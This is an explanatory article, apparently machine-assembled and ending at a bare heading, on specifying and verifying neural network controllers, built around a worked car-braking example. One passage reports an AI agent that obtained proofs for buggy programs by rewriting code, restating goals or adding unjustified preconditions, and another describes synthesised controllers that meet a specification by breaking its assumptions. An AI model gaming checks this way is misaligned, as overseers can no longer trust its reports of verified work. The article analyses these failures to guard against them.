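# Excluding inputs by specification when verifying learned controllers

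## What a verification result says about inputs

A learned controller is a neural network that turns measurements of a physical system into commands to it. Engineers train such networks for jobs where the right command is hard to write down by hand. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) list autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power systems among the uses. The controller and the physical system form a closed loop. The network reads the state and issues a command, which changes the state, and a fraction of a second later the network reads the new state.

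Testing a controller means running it on some inputs and looking at the outputs. Verifying it means proving mathematically that every input in a stated set gives an acceptable output or behaviour. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a test checks one input vector, while a proof covers the whole set of admissible ones. Somebody has to specify which inputs are admissible, and the proof does not apply to any input they leave out. An exclusion is the decision to leave an input out, together with the reason for it.

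### The question and its possible answers

Verification tools for neural networks mostly answer questions of one form: for every x in X, does f(x) satisfy the property? Here f is the network, x is one complete set of measurements, and X is the set of inputs under consideration. The precondition is the part of the specification that says which inputs belong to X. The property (many authors call it the postcondition) says what the output must look like. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the two together as an implication that must hold for all x:

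P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))

The specification has the form "P implies Q", where P is the precondition and Q is the property. An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so an input that fails P satisfies the specification whatever the network does with it.

ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. Its network takes five measurements of the encounter between two aircraft (distance, angles, speeds) and picks one of five advisories. Under Property 3 of its specification, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The verifier takes this property as an interval for each of the five measurements and a constraint on the output.

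A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the precondition but breaks the required property. If it finds one, the specification is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that input. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the specification. The tool that Li and colleagues describe reports "falsified" in the first case, "verified" in the second, and "unknown" when it can't establish either.

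The annual competition for such tools relies on counterexamples being easy to check. When two tools contradict each other, the organisers accept the reported violation only if its counterexample holds up, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

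### A braking controller small enough to check by hand

Take a car with something ahead of it. The controller gets two measurements, the gap d in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second, which is the rate at which the gap shrinks. The whole network is a single neuron:

u = max(0, v − d/5)

The output u is the braking command, and zero means no braking. The controller must output a positive u whenever d is at most v²/10.

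The term v²/10 is the distance in metres that a car needs to lose a closing speed of v when braking at a steady 5 m/s². It comes from the general formula v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) uses this formula as the braking term in its safe following distance, which also includes a reaction-time term that the example leaves out. Under the rule, the car should already be braking once the gap is no longer than v²/10.

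The network breaks this rule at v = 60 m/s and d = 330 m. The stopping distance is 360 m, so the rule requires braking, but the network outputs max(0, 60 − 66) = 0, so it does not brake. At 60 m/s the network brakes only when the gap is below 300 m, so every gap from 300 to 360 m is a counterexample.

Now add a precondition: v is at most 45. The proof takes one line. If d is at most v²/10, then

v − d/5 ≥ v − v²/50 = v(1 − v/50)

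and the right-hand side is positive for every v strictly between 0 and 50. At v = 45 the network starts braking below 225 m and the rule requires it from 202.5 m, which leaves 22.5 m in hand. The network is the same one that failed a moment ago.

At v = 0 and d = 0 the rule applies, because 0 ≤ 0, but the network outputs zero, which violates it. This counterexample is harmless because the car is touching the obstacle and not moving towards it, but a verifier would still report it, so the precondition has to read 0 < v ≤ 45. The rule holds for all positive v below 50 but also fails at exactly v = 50, d = 250.

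Edges like these caused trouble in earlier editions of the competition, which accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that widening the input region even slightly can turn a provable instance into a refutable one, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026 the organisers have allowed no tolerance when checking a counterexample's inputs against the precondition.

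Verifiers work without the algebra above, and the simplest push ranges of values through the network, a method called interval bound propagation. For speeds from 40 to 45 m/s, the rule reaches gaps of up to 202.5 m, so let d run from 0 to 202.5. The smallest possible value of v − d/5 is then 40 − 40.5 = −0.5, which allows u to be zero, and the result is "unknown". This happens because the calculation pairs the lowest speed with the longest gap. The rule does not cover that pair, since at 40 m/s it requires braking only at gaps of 160 m or less.

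Splitting the band in two fixes this. For speeds from 40 to 42.5, the rule applies only to distances up to about 180.6 m, so v − d/5 is at least 3.8. For speeds from 42.5 to 45, v − d/5 is at least 2. Both lower bounds are positive, so the rule holds across the band. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) describes the general procedure. The tool keeps splitting the input region until every piece passes, which proves the property, or one piece violates it, which refutes it. In the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially, so some tools stop at a fixed depth and return "unknown".

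### One command or a whole drive

The algebra proves an open-loop claim about the braking rule. The claim covers a single call of the network, from one pair of measurements to one command, and does not model the car's motion. For example, when v = 40 and d = 10, the rule requires braking, the network outputs u = 38, and the specification holds. However, stopping from that speed at 5 m/s² takes 160 m, and the car has only 10 m available.

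Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, note that a state may be safe in itself and yet leave no action that avoids a later collision, for example because a car is already going too fast. The command that made the collision unavoidable may have come many steps earlier. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, conclude that open-loop analysis alone cannot justify the safety of a system controlled by a neural network.

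A closed-loop claim is about behaviour over time. At each step, the network's command goes into the equations of motion, which give the next state as F(x, f(x)), where F is the physics and f is still the network. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also allows a bounded disturbance at each step. It defines the system as safe if every run from the permitted starting states reaches a goal region and no run touches an unsafe state within the time horizon.

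For the braking example, such a claim would need a set of starting states, a time horizon and a model of how hard the car actually slows for a given u. Even without the full model, a closed-loop consequence of the failure at 60 m/s is easy to calculate. The network first brakes when the gap falls below 300 m. If the car then decelerates at a constant 5 m/s², it still hits at √(3600 − 3000), or about 24 m/s.

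Closed-loop claims also have preconditions, which can be very narrow. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a cruise-control benchmark in which the following car starts at between 30 and 30.2 m/s and the car ahead at between 32 and 32.2 m/s, with 79 to 100 m between them. The car ahead then slows down. The property to prove is that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. A proof of this does not cover drives in which the following car starts at 31 m/s, or anything that happens after those 5 seconds.

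Teuber and colleagues object to the time limit in particular, since the safety of a cruise control should not depend on the length of the trip. They first prove from the physics that any controller whose commands stay within certain limits is safe indefinitely. An open-loop tool then checks that the network's commands stay within those limits in every state where the guarantee applies. An open-loop result can therefore support a closed-loop claim when it is combined with a proof about the physics. As with the braking rule, limits derived from physics tend to contain terms like v², but standard tools accept only linear constraints, so the researchers had to build a layer on top to handle nonlinear ones.

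Closed-loop verification is also the less mature of the two. Akinwande and colleagues ran their tool on 12 benchmark instances from the 2025 ARCH competition. In four, the specification does not hold, and the tool certified six of the other eight. The remaining two may still be safe, because the tool over-approximates the states the system can reach, and the over-approximation can overlap an unsafe region the real system never enters.

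### What a smaller precondition changes

If a property holds for every input in X, it holds for every input in any subset of X. The reverse does not follow, so narrowing a precondition can make a property provable when it wasn't before. Lowering the maximum permitted speed from 60 m/s to 45 m/s turned a failed proof into a successful one without changing the network. The network still does nothing at v = 60, d = 330, but the new result does not cover that input. In the extreme case, a precondition that no input can meet, such as v below 45 and also above 50, makes every property provable of every network.

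Proofs do rely on unjustified preconditions in practice, at least with ordinary software. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) had an AI agent produce machine-checked proofs for 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones, with no restrictions on how it got them. The agent produced proofs for 98% of each group. It mostly did so by rewriting the code or restating the goal, but 56% of the proofs also contained an unjustified precondition.

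Lahiri's own method is stricter because it fixes the precondition before the agent can see what it has to prove. It still verified five programs labelled as buggy, three of them because the precondition was too strong. One of the three read nested parentheses and failed on the empty string and on strings with stray spaces. The precondition required a non-empty string with no leading, trailing or doubled spaces, which excluded the failing inputs.

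Another of the five cases looks the same but is fine. A sorting program failed only on negative numbers, which the precondition excluded. The program's documentation had promised non-negative integers from the start, so the proof was right and the label "buggy" was wrong. The two cases have the same logic and differ only in a line of documentation, which no verifier had checked. The percentages come from short Python functions and an agent under pressure to find a proof, so there is no reason to expect the same figures for controllers. The mechanism does carry over, because the implication being proved is the same.

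One response is to grade the precondition itself. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores a precondition on whether it admits inputs known to be valid for a program and rejects inputs on which the program is known to fail. An overly strict precondition scores lower because it rejects valid inputs, which the property then doesn't cover. For the braking controller, the result depends on whether 60 m/s at 330 m is a valid input.

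### Impossible, forbidden or merely rare

A closing speed of 60 m/s (216 km/h) is extreme for one car catching up with another on a motorway, but two cars driving towards each other at an ordinary 108 km/h each reach it. A wrong-way driver could therefore still give the controller this input, even though traffic law forbids it. The input is presumably rare, but analysing the network cannot show how rare, because that depends on roads and drivers.

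Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will actually meet in operation, which they call the data manifold, and that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. This is hard to dispute for inputs that never arrive. However, they concede that the manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition, and that the common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples. For the car, this substitute may leave out inputs that matter. Recordings of ordinary driving may well contain no wrong-way driver, in which case the specification excludes 60 m/s even though the car can still encounter it on the road.

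An engineer could try to justify keeping the 45 m/s limit in four ways. First, higher closing speeds may be impossible because nothing in the system as built could deliver them to the controller. Second, they may fall outside the stated operating conditions because the manufacturer offers the function only for roads without oncoming traffic, even though an oncoming car may still appear there. Third, they may occur so rarely that the designers accept the risk. Fourth, a separate check may monitor the closing speed and switch braking to a simpler controller before the network's output can affect the car. The first justification fails for an ordinary car on a public road, because a wrong-way driver could produce such a speed. Each of the others would need its own evidence, which the proof that v(1 − v/50) is positive does not provide.

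## When leaving an input out is justified

Whichever of these four reasons an engineer gives for the 45 m/s limit, it supplies only part of a longer argument. That argument leads from a theorem about a network to a claim about a car on a road, and it has four premises:

1. Every input in X gives an acceptable output, and there is a proof of this.
2. Every input that reaches the controller lies in X, or the system catches it in time.
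3. Whatever the system does after catching an input is safe.
4. The numbers that the controller receives describe the real situation.

A verifier's proof covers only the inputs in the specified set X. For every input left out, someone has to show separately that it never reaches the controller, or that it does no harm if it does.

### What the environment has to contribute

Software engineers worked out this division of labour long before anyone verified neural networks. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement R is a condition the customer wants to hold in the world, such as a lift stopping level with the floor. A specification S constrains only the signals that pass between the machine and the world. An environment assertion E states something that is true of the world however the machine behaves. The three fit together as

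E, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from E and S by logic, with no further knowledge of the world.

In Jackson's lift, a sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Both facts belong to E. The specification, S, requires the machine to switch the motor off when the sensor comes on, so the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn brakes let the car coast for 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches too high. The software still does exactly what S requires, so checking it against S would not find the fault.

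Jackson developed these ideas with Pamela Zave, and their paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* also came out in 1997. In Zave's summary, only the environment matters for requirements.

For a learned controller, the verified implication P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) takes the place of S, and the claim that arriving inputs satisfy P belongs to E. Jackson's definition requires that claim to be true whatever the controller does and to describe the world as it will be once the system is running. Jackson warns that a new system can change traffic patterns and human habits in ways that are very hard to predict. If drivers leave smaller gaps because they trust the automatic brakes, recordings from before the brakes went on sale are poor evidence about the gaps the controller will encounter.

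Engineers who build systems out of components express the same division as assume-guarantee contracts. A contract is a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. In the definition that *Pacti* (2023) uses, a component implements the contract if it meets G whenever its environment meets A. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) works with an equivalent "saturated" form, which replaces G by

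G ∪ (M \ A)

where M is the set of all possible behaviours. The added part, M \ A, contains every behaviour in which the assumption fails, and all of them count as acceptable. If a contract assumes closing speeds of at most 45 m/s, a controller that accelerates towards the obstacle at 46 m/s still implements it.

Another part of the system, or the outside world, therefore has to make the assumption true. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers verify each component separately and then show that the guarantees of one satisfy the assumptions of the next. This matters most for systems with learned parts, because a faithful model of the whole system is generally too large to build and verify. An assumption remains unsupported if no component can guarantee it. For example, a speed limiter can guarantee the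 car's own speed, but no component of the car can guarantee the speed of an oncoming car.

### Objections to the premises

A correct proof can still be about the wrong property. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, count writing safety specifications for learned components among the main obstacles to such guarantees. An error rate is a fairly natural specification for an object detector, but a control task has no such obvious measure. A written derivation like the one for the lift would answer the objection. It would derive the requirement from the proved property and a list of environment assertions, with a measurement to support every number.

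The assumption that every arriving input lies in X is a claim about the world, and it is hardest to defend where people most want to use learned controllers. Bensalem and colleagues observe that people often use a learned component because the environment is open and changing, as in city traffic, and such environments are difficult to analyze systematically. The evidence has to match the reason for the exclusion. If engineers call an input impossible, they need an argument based on the system as built. If they call it rare, they need data on how often it occurs. If they rely on a check to catch it, they need to show that the check does so early enough.

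Detecting an excluded input achieves little if the system then behaves badly. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st arrives, the assumption is false, and a system built only to satisfy "assumption implies guarantee" may stop serving all planes. Making the extra plane wait or responding a little more slowly would be far better, but the implication holds whatever the system does once the assumption is false.

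Bloem and colleagues discuss ways to give that credit. The simplest gives a higher score whenever the guarantee holds, whether or not the assumption does. Another, called k-resilience, requires the guarantees to hold despite up to k violations of the assumptions between violation-free periods long enough for the system to recover. When a second controller takes over after an alarm, the corresponding evidence is a proof that it is safe from every state in which the alarm can go off, accounting for the distance the car covers before the switch. That proof also has a precondition, to which the same four premises apply. The second controller is worth having only if its precondition is easier to justify than the first one's.

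The last premise failed at Warsaw airport on 14 September 1993, when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in a thunderstorm. According to O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, the computer-controlled brakes did not work for nine seconds because the system had not registered the landing. A safety feature also held back the reverse thrust, because using it in flight would be catastrophic. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and over an earth bank. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams* records that two people died. The inquiry found that the braking software had worked as specified.

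A check on whether inputs lie in X would probably not have helped, since "airborne" is an ordinary input for an aircraft's computer. The same can happen to the braking car. If the true closing speed is 60 m/s at 330 m but a faulty radar reports 44 m/s, the input (44, 330) still satisfies the precondition. At 44 m/s the rule requires braking only from 193.6 m, so the network correctly outputs zero for that input, but the car should have started braking 30 m earlier. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* makes the general point that contracts are not enough if the interfaces between components don't preserve the meaning of what passes through them.

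Engineers can answer this objection by measuring the largest sensor error and proving the property for every reading within that error of the true state. This can be a stricter requirement than it looks. If the gap reading is 10 m too long, the braking network still brakes by the point the rule requires at 45 m/s, where its margin is 22.5 m. At 1 m/s its margin is only 4.9 m, so the same error makes it fail to brake by that point.

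### Proofs that hold for no good reason

Model checking is the automatic verification of hardware and software designs against formulas about their behaviour over time. Its users found early on that a formula can pass for the wrong reason. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the standard example, "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". A system in which no request ever occurs satisfies this vacuously, even if it could not acknowledge one. They cite a 1997 observation from IBM's research laboratory in Haifa that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that every such pass points to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure is old and comes from hardware, so it is not a reliable estimate for neural controllers.

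The simplest vacuous proof has a precondition that no input satisfies, such as a speed both below 45 and above 50 m/s. Any program passes such a specification, and any program also passes one whose property is always true. For these reasons, *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates specifications written by language models, treats acceptance by a verifier as insufficient. Asking a solver for an input that satisfies the precondition can show whether one exists.

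A precondition can also admit many inputs but none that test the required behavior. Suppose the braking network's precondition were v ≤ 45 and d ≥ 210. Millions of ordinary traffic situations satisfy it. But at speeds up to 45 m/s, the rule requires braking only at gaps of up to 202.5 m, so it never requires braking under this precondition, and a network that never brakes would pass.

Gurfinkel and Chechik describe a test that catches this. A part of a formula is irrelevant if replacing it with anything else leaves the formula true. When the part occurs only once, a single replacement is enough. Here one would replace "u is positive" with "false" and run the verifier again. If the altered specification still passes, the proof did not depend on the network's output. The test becomes harder when the part occurs several times, because under the original definition adding an unrelated variable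 to the model could change the verdict. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition without this defect. Checking it can take a great deal of computation in general, but for an important class of formulas it takes no more than ordinary model checking.

Closed-loop properties need a further check, because a formula that is fine in itself can be vacuous for a particular system. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) writes a new formula for each precondition, stating that it never occurs, and tests the system's recorded behaviour against that formula. Any recording that satisfies the new formula satisfies the original requirement only vacuously. For example, a thousand simulated drives with no obstacle nearby would all satisfy a requirement to brake for obstacles, but this test would flag every one of them as vacuous.

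O'Reilly's *Formal verification's greatest bloopers* lists vacuity as one reason "formally proven" chip designs turned out to contain errors. Two of the safeguards it recommends are easy to apply to controllers. One is to have the tool produce a run that reaches each interesting case. The other is to check the assumptions in simulation, which can reveal that ordinary operation violates them.

### Preconditions fitted to the counterexamples

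When a verifier returns a counterexample, an engineer can retrain the network or narrow the precondition to exclude that input. Narrowing it is often legitimate. Bloem and colleagues note that engineers typically add assumptions only as they need them. A counterexample may remind someone of a fact about the world that nobody had written down, as happened with the stationary car already touching its obstacle.

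The trouble starts when the engineer repeats the step until the proof goes through. Each round removes the latest counterexample, and the process stops when the network has no failures left inside the precondition. Taken to its limit, this makes P(x) the same condition as Q(f(x)), and the specification becomes

Q(f(x)) ⇒ Q(f(x))

which is true of every network. The replacement test for vacuity does not detect this. The precondition may admit a great many interesting inputs, and the network really does behave well on all of them. What is missing is any reason to think that only those inputs will arrive.

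In contract theory, one contract refines another, and can safely replace it, only if it assumes no more (A₂ ⊇ A₁) and guarantees no less (G₂ ⊆ G₁). *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) likewise ranks contracts higher when they have weaker assumptions and stronger promises. Lowering the permitted closing speed from 60 to 45 m/s shrinks the assumption set A, so the new contract does not refine the old one. Anyone who relied on the controller at speeds up to 60 m/s has to redo that part of the safety argument.

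A good reason for excluding an input can be stated without mentioning the counterexample. It would justify the exclusion even if the network handled the input perfectly, and it still applies after retraining, when the network may fail on other inputs. "The function switches off on roads with oncoming traffic" is a good reason if it is true, but "The network does not brake at 60 m/s and 330 m" is not, because it only describes the failure. Lahiri's rule of fixing the precondition before giving the prover its task serves the same purpose, though it may also rule out some legitimate corrections.

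### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Research on reactive synthesis shows why it matters that E hold whatever the machine does, as Jackson requires. A synthesis tool takes a formula of the form "assumption implies guarantee" and constructs a controller that satisfies it in every environment. The controller can satisfy the formula by making the assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured, then injures one of them in the last few minutes.

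Their technical example is a system that must grant every request in the next time step. It may assume that requests keep coming forever and that no request is repeated before a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment must either repeat a request too early or stop making requests. Either choice breaks the assumption, so the system meets its specification without granting anything.

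Synthesis tools do produce controllers that satisfy their specification by making its assumption fail. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes giving the tool slugs a maze of six cells, with one robot to control and a second robot acting as a moving obstacle. Each robot had two corners to visit repeatedly, and the tool could assume that the obstacle would keep visiting its own. The sensible strategy is for the robots to take turns in the narrow middle passage. Instead, the controlled robot waited until the obstacle moved to the upper half, then drove to the obstacle's lower corner and stayed there forever. If the obstacle was slow to start, the robot parked in the passage. In both cases the obstacle could no longer make its visits, so the assumption failed and the robot no longer had to visit its own corners.

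The GR(1) in the title is a restricted class of formulas for which synthesis takes time quadratic in the size of the model. Majumdar and colleagues add a condition called non-conflictingness, which requires that at every point in a run the environment still has some way to fulfil its recurring obligations. With this condition, their algorithm finds the turn-taking strategy, and its worst-case running time is still quadratic. The condition can't be written into the original formula because it depends on which continuations remain possible at each moment, and that can't be determined from a single run.

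Bloem and colleagues also review a stricter safeguard, which is to check that the environment can fulfil the assumption whatever the system does. They call this check rather strong, and it is close to Jackson's standard. Many assumptions about a closed loop would fail it. For example, a car's closing speed depends partly on the car itself, and a controller that accelerates hard enough can push that speed past 45 m/s on its own. The braking specification then no longer applies. Engineers who make such an assumption have to prove that the controller itself never drives the system out of X.

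These examples come from synthesis, where a tool searches for any strategy that satisfies a formula. Training a network is a different kind of search, but it could find the same loophole if the reward ignored everything after the assumption failed.

### How much an exclusion leaves out

The braking network fails on 3.9% of the area covered by pairs of speed and gap for which the rule requires braking, at speeds up to 60 m/s. The 45 m/s limit excludes 58% of that area because it removes every gap at higher speeds, including short ones at which the network brakes correctly.

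The precondition d < 5v would exclude only the 3.9% of inputs that fail. But that is just the condition under which the network brakes, and nothing on the road keeps the gap below five times the speed. A speed limit excludes far more inputs, but it describes the traffic, and a separate device could check it.

Real networks are too complicated for calculus, so researchers compute approximations. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that encloses the preimage of the bad outputs, which is the set of all inputs that lead to them. INVPROP picks a direction in the input space and computes a bound on how far these bad inputs can extend in that direction. It cuts away the space beyond each bound, and the region left after many cuts contains all the bad inputs. Everything outside that region is provably safe, so engineers only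 have to justify excluding the inputs inside it.

The enclosure has to be tight to be useful. Kotha and colleagues tested their method, INVPROP, on a simple moving object described by its position and velocity, with an obstacle in its path. They traced the states that lead to a collision back as far as ten steps. INVPROP's region had 1.46 times the volume of the true set. The best earlier method gave a region 4,021 times too large and took more than twice as long. With that result, engineers would have had to justify excluding thousands of harmless states for every dangerous one.

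On a six-dimensional model of a quadrotor drone, INVPROP's region was 257 times smaller than the earlier method's best. Kotha and colleagues expect shapes more complicated than a box to be difficult to use in higher dimensions, and the computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses a similar enclosure to speed up verification. Its tool repeatedly discards inputs it has proved safe, and if none remain, it has verified the network.

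Counting methods estimate the violation rate, which *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines as the share of inputs satisfying the precondition that break the property. Computing this rate exactly is at least as hard as finding a single counterexample, and the paper's exact counter ran for 24 hours on ACAS Xu networks without finishing. Its approximate method samples some violations, splits the region so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It continues splitting until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly, then scales the count up to the whole region. The method runs this whole procedure 350 times and keeps the lowest estimate, which has at most a 2⁻⁷ (about 0.8%) probability of exceeding the true rate.

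They applied it to property 2 of ACAS Xu, which requires that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The property fails for 34 of the 45 networks. For network 2.7, the violation rate is between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence. On a grid with three decimal digits, the lower bound amounts to 23,547 failing inputs, where an ordinary verifier would report one. An engineer who hoped to exclude a single counterexample would therefore have a whole region of inputs to explain.

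The violation rate weights every input equally, but in real traffic some inputs are more common than others. Bensalem and colleagues define a network's error as the total probability of the inputs on which it is wrong, using an operational profile that states how likely each input is in service. The two measures are equivalent only if all inputs are equally likely. A network with a violation rate of 2.35% could therefore fail often or never, depending on which encounters aircraft have in service.

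## Inputs that cannot occur

An input is infeasible if it cannot reach the controller in the system as built. Infeasibility is the most useful of the four reasons for excluding an input, because the network's output on an infeasible input is irrelevant. It is also the only one of the four that can sometimes be proved mathematically, given a description of the system. Some inputs are infeasible whatever the controller does, and others only because the system never produces them under this controller.

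### Number formats and geometry

The easiest way to prove that an input cannot occur is to use the sensor's encoding. Suppose the radar in the braking car sends the closing speed as an 8-bit number that counts steps of 0.25 m/s. Eight bits give 256 values, starting at zero, so the highest speed it can send is 63.75 m/s, and a proof about the network can ignore 70 m/s. This encoding doesn't justify the 45 m/s limit, since the radar can still send 60 m/s. Steps of 0.125 m/s would justify it, because the highest reading would then be 31.875 m/s.

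The finer steps would make the car more dangerous, though. If the radar caps speeds that are too high for the format, a wrong-way driver closing at 60 m/s appears to the network as 31.875 m/s. The network then starts braking at 159 m, when the car needs 360 m to stop. The exclusion is still sound, because the network never receives a higher value, but the reading no longer matches the actual closing speed. Excluding a value because the format cannot represent it therefore also requires finding out what the sensor sends instead.

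Some combinations of input values are geometrically impossible. In one benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a network balances a pole on a moving cart and receives the sine and cosine of the pole's angle as separate inputs. A box-shaped precondition restricts each input to an interval, such as −1 to 1, and so admits the pair (0, 0), which no angle produces. The squares of an angle's sine and cosine always add to 1, so the possible pairs form a circle, and almost every pair in the box is infeasible. Narrower intervals help only partly. For angles within 0.1 radians of upright, the cosine lies between 0.995 and 1, but the box still contains the impossible pair of sine 0 and cosine 0.995.

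If a verifier reports a counterexample whose sine and cosine inputs are not on the unit circle, an engineer can discard it without knowing anything about the cart or pole. It is better to make the angle the input and compute the sine and cosine from it. A tool that keeps only one interval per quantity will bring some impossible pairs back, but splitting the range of angles keeps them few. Excluding these pairs is justified only if both numbers come from one measured angle. Two separate sensors would each add their own noise and move the pair off the circle, and an attacker who can falsify the readings could also supply such a pair.

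### Following the loop forward

The reachable set contains all the states that the closed loop can get into from its permitted starting states. If X₀ is the set of starting states, F the physics and f the network, then the states possible one step later are

Xₜ₊₁ = { F(x, f(x)) : x in Xₜ }

and the reachable set is the union of X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on. Where the model includes a disturbance such as wind, each step collects the next states for every disturbance the model allows.

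Li and colleagues note that computing the exact set of possible next states is intractable when the physics is nonlinear and the controller is a neural network. Forward analysis therefore computes a larger set at each step, which is guaranteed to contain all of those states, and starts the next step from that set.

In the braking car example, the network commands a deceleration once a second, and the brakes deliver at most 5 m/s². The car starts at a closing speed of 40 to 42 m/s and a gap of 180 to 190 m. The network then commands at least 40 − 38 = 2 m/s² and at most 42 − 36 = 6 m/s², so the car loses between 2 and 5 m/s in the first second. A tool that keeps one interval per quantity computes a new speed between 40 − 5 = 35 and 42 − 2 = 40 m/s, and a new gap between 139 and 152.5 m.

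The true range of speeds is narrower, from 36 to 38 m/s, because the new speed is the larger of d/5 and v − 5. The interval calculation combined the highest speed with the gentlest braking, but at 42 m/s the network always outputs a braking value of at least 4.

Speeds of 39 m/s and 41 m/s after one second are both impossible, but the tool can exclude only 41 m/s, because 39 m/s lies inside the computed box. At the start, the computed set contains every state the system can be in. If it does so at step t, it also does at step t + 1, because the tool includes the successors of every state in the set. So at any step, a state outside the computed set can't occur. The approximation can only err by keeping states that never occur.

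Keeping inputs that cannot occur prevents the tool from ruling out a collision. The computed box includes a speed of 40 m/s at a gap of 139 m, but stopping from that speed takes 160 m even with full braking. From every state the car can actually be in at that moment, full braking would stop it with at least 3.6 m to spare.

The next step starts from the oversized box, and the excess tends to grow. Akinwande and colleagues call this version "concrete". Their tighter "symbolic" version bounds each later state with linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves connections such as the one between speed and braking. Since every control step adds some error, controllers that update more often are harder to verify. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that this is awkward, because updating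 more often normally improves control.

### Invariants and unlimited time

Forward analysis produces one set of states for each step and has to stop after some number of steps. An inductive invariant is a single set that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave in one step. The system therefore cannot leave it in any number of steps, so states outside it can never occur.

Forward analysis sometimes produces an invariant by itself. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues study an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They divide the state space into a finite number of cells and work out which cells each one can lead to. They then add successors to the starting cells until no new cells appear, and the resulting set is an inductive invariant. The method suits their aircraft, whose state is two numbers, but the number of cells multiplies with each added dimension.

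Teuber and colleagues get the invariant from physics instead. Their combination of a physics proof and an open-loop check is called VerSAILLE. It starts with a control envelope, which lists the permitted actions for each state and leaves the choice among them open. Their main example is a car following another that drives at constant speed. The envelope always permits braking at the maximum rate B. It permits coasting or any other acceleration only if the car could still stop in time afterwards, given that the controller may not act again for up to T seconds. With d for the gap and v for the closing speed, the invariant is

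d > 0 and 2Bd ≥ v²

For B = 5 m/s², the second part becomes d ≥ v²/10, where v²/10 is the stopping distance from the braking example. A proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software and physics, shows that if a controller takes only permitted actions, the car stays inside this set and never hits the car ahead.

For the open-loop check, an existing technique called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that describes which actions are permitted in which states. The question for the verifier is then

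state in the invariant ⇒ the network's action is permitted

The invariant is the precondition, and every state outside it drops out.

The precondition assumes that the system stays inside the invariant, which the proof is also meant to show. This isn't circular, because there can be no first step on which the system leaves. Before such a step the system would still be inside, where the verifier has found the network's action to be permitted, and the physics proof shows that no permitted action leads outside. The soundness theorem of VerSAILLE makes this precise. If the envelope proof is valid and a sound verifier finds no state in the invariant where the network takes a forbidden action, the closed loop with the network is safe for any number of steps. Unlike the robot in the maze, a controller that passes therefore can't make the assumption used to verify it false.

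The input that broke the braking rule, 60 m/s at 330 m, lies outside the invariant because the car needs 360 m to stop. VerSAILLE would exclude it, but the network would still fail at 60 m/s and 362 m, where the car is inside the invariant and the network does not brake. A tenth of a second later the gap is 356 m, and the car has left the invariant. The new counterexample occurs at the last moment when the controller could still have stopped the car in time.

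The network fails even when speed is limited to 45 m/s. At 45 m/s with a gap of 202.5 m, which is on the edge of the invariant, only full braking is enough, but the network commands 4.5 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the stopping distance is 198.47 m and the gap is only 198.02 m. On the edge, the network commands full braking only at speeds between roughly 5.7 and 44.3 m/s. The original rule required only some braking.

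### Limits taken from the training data

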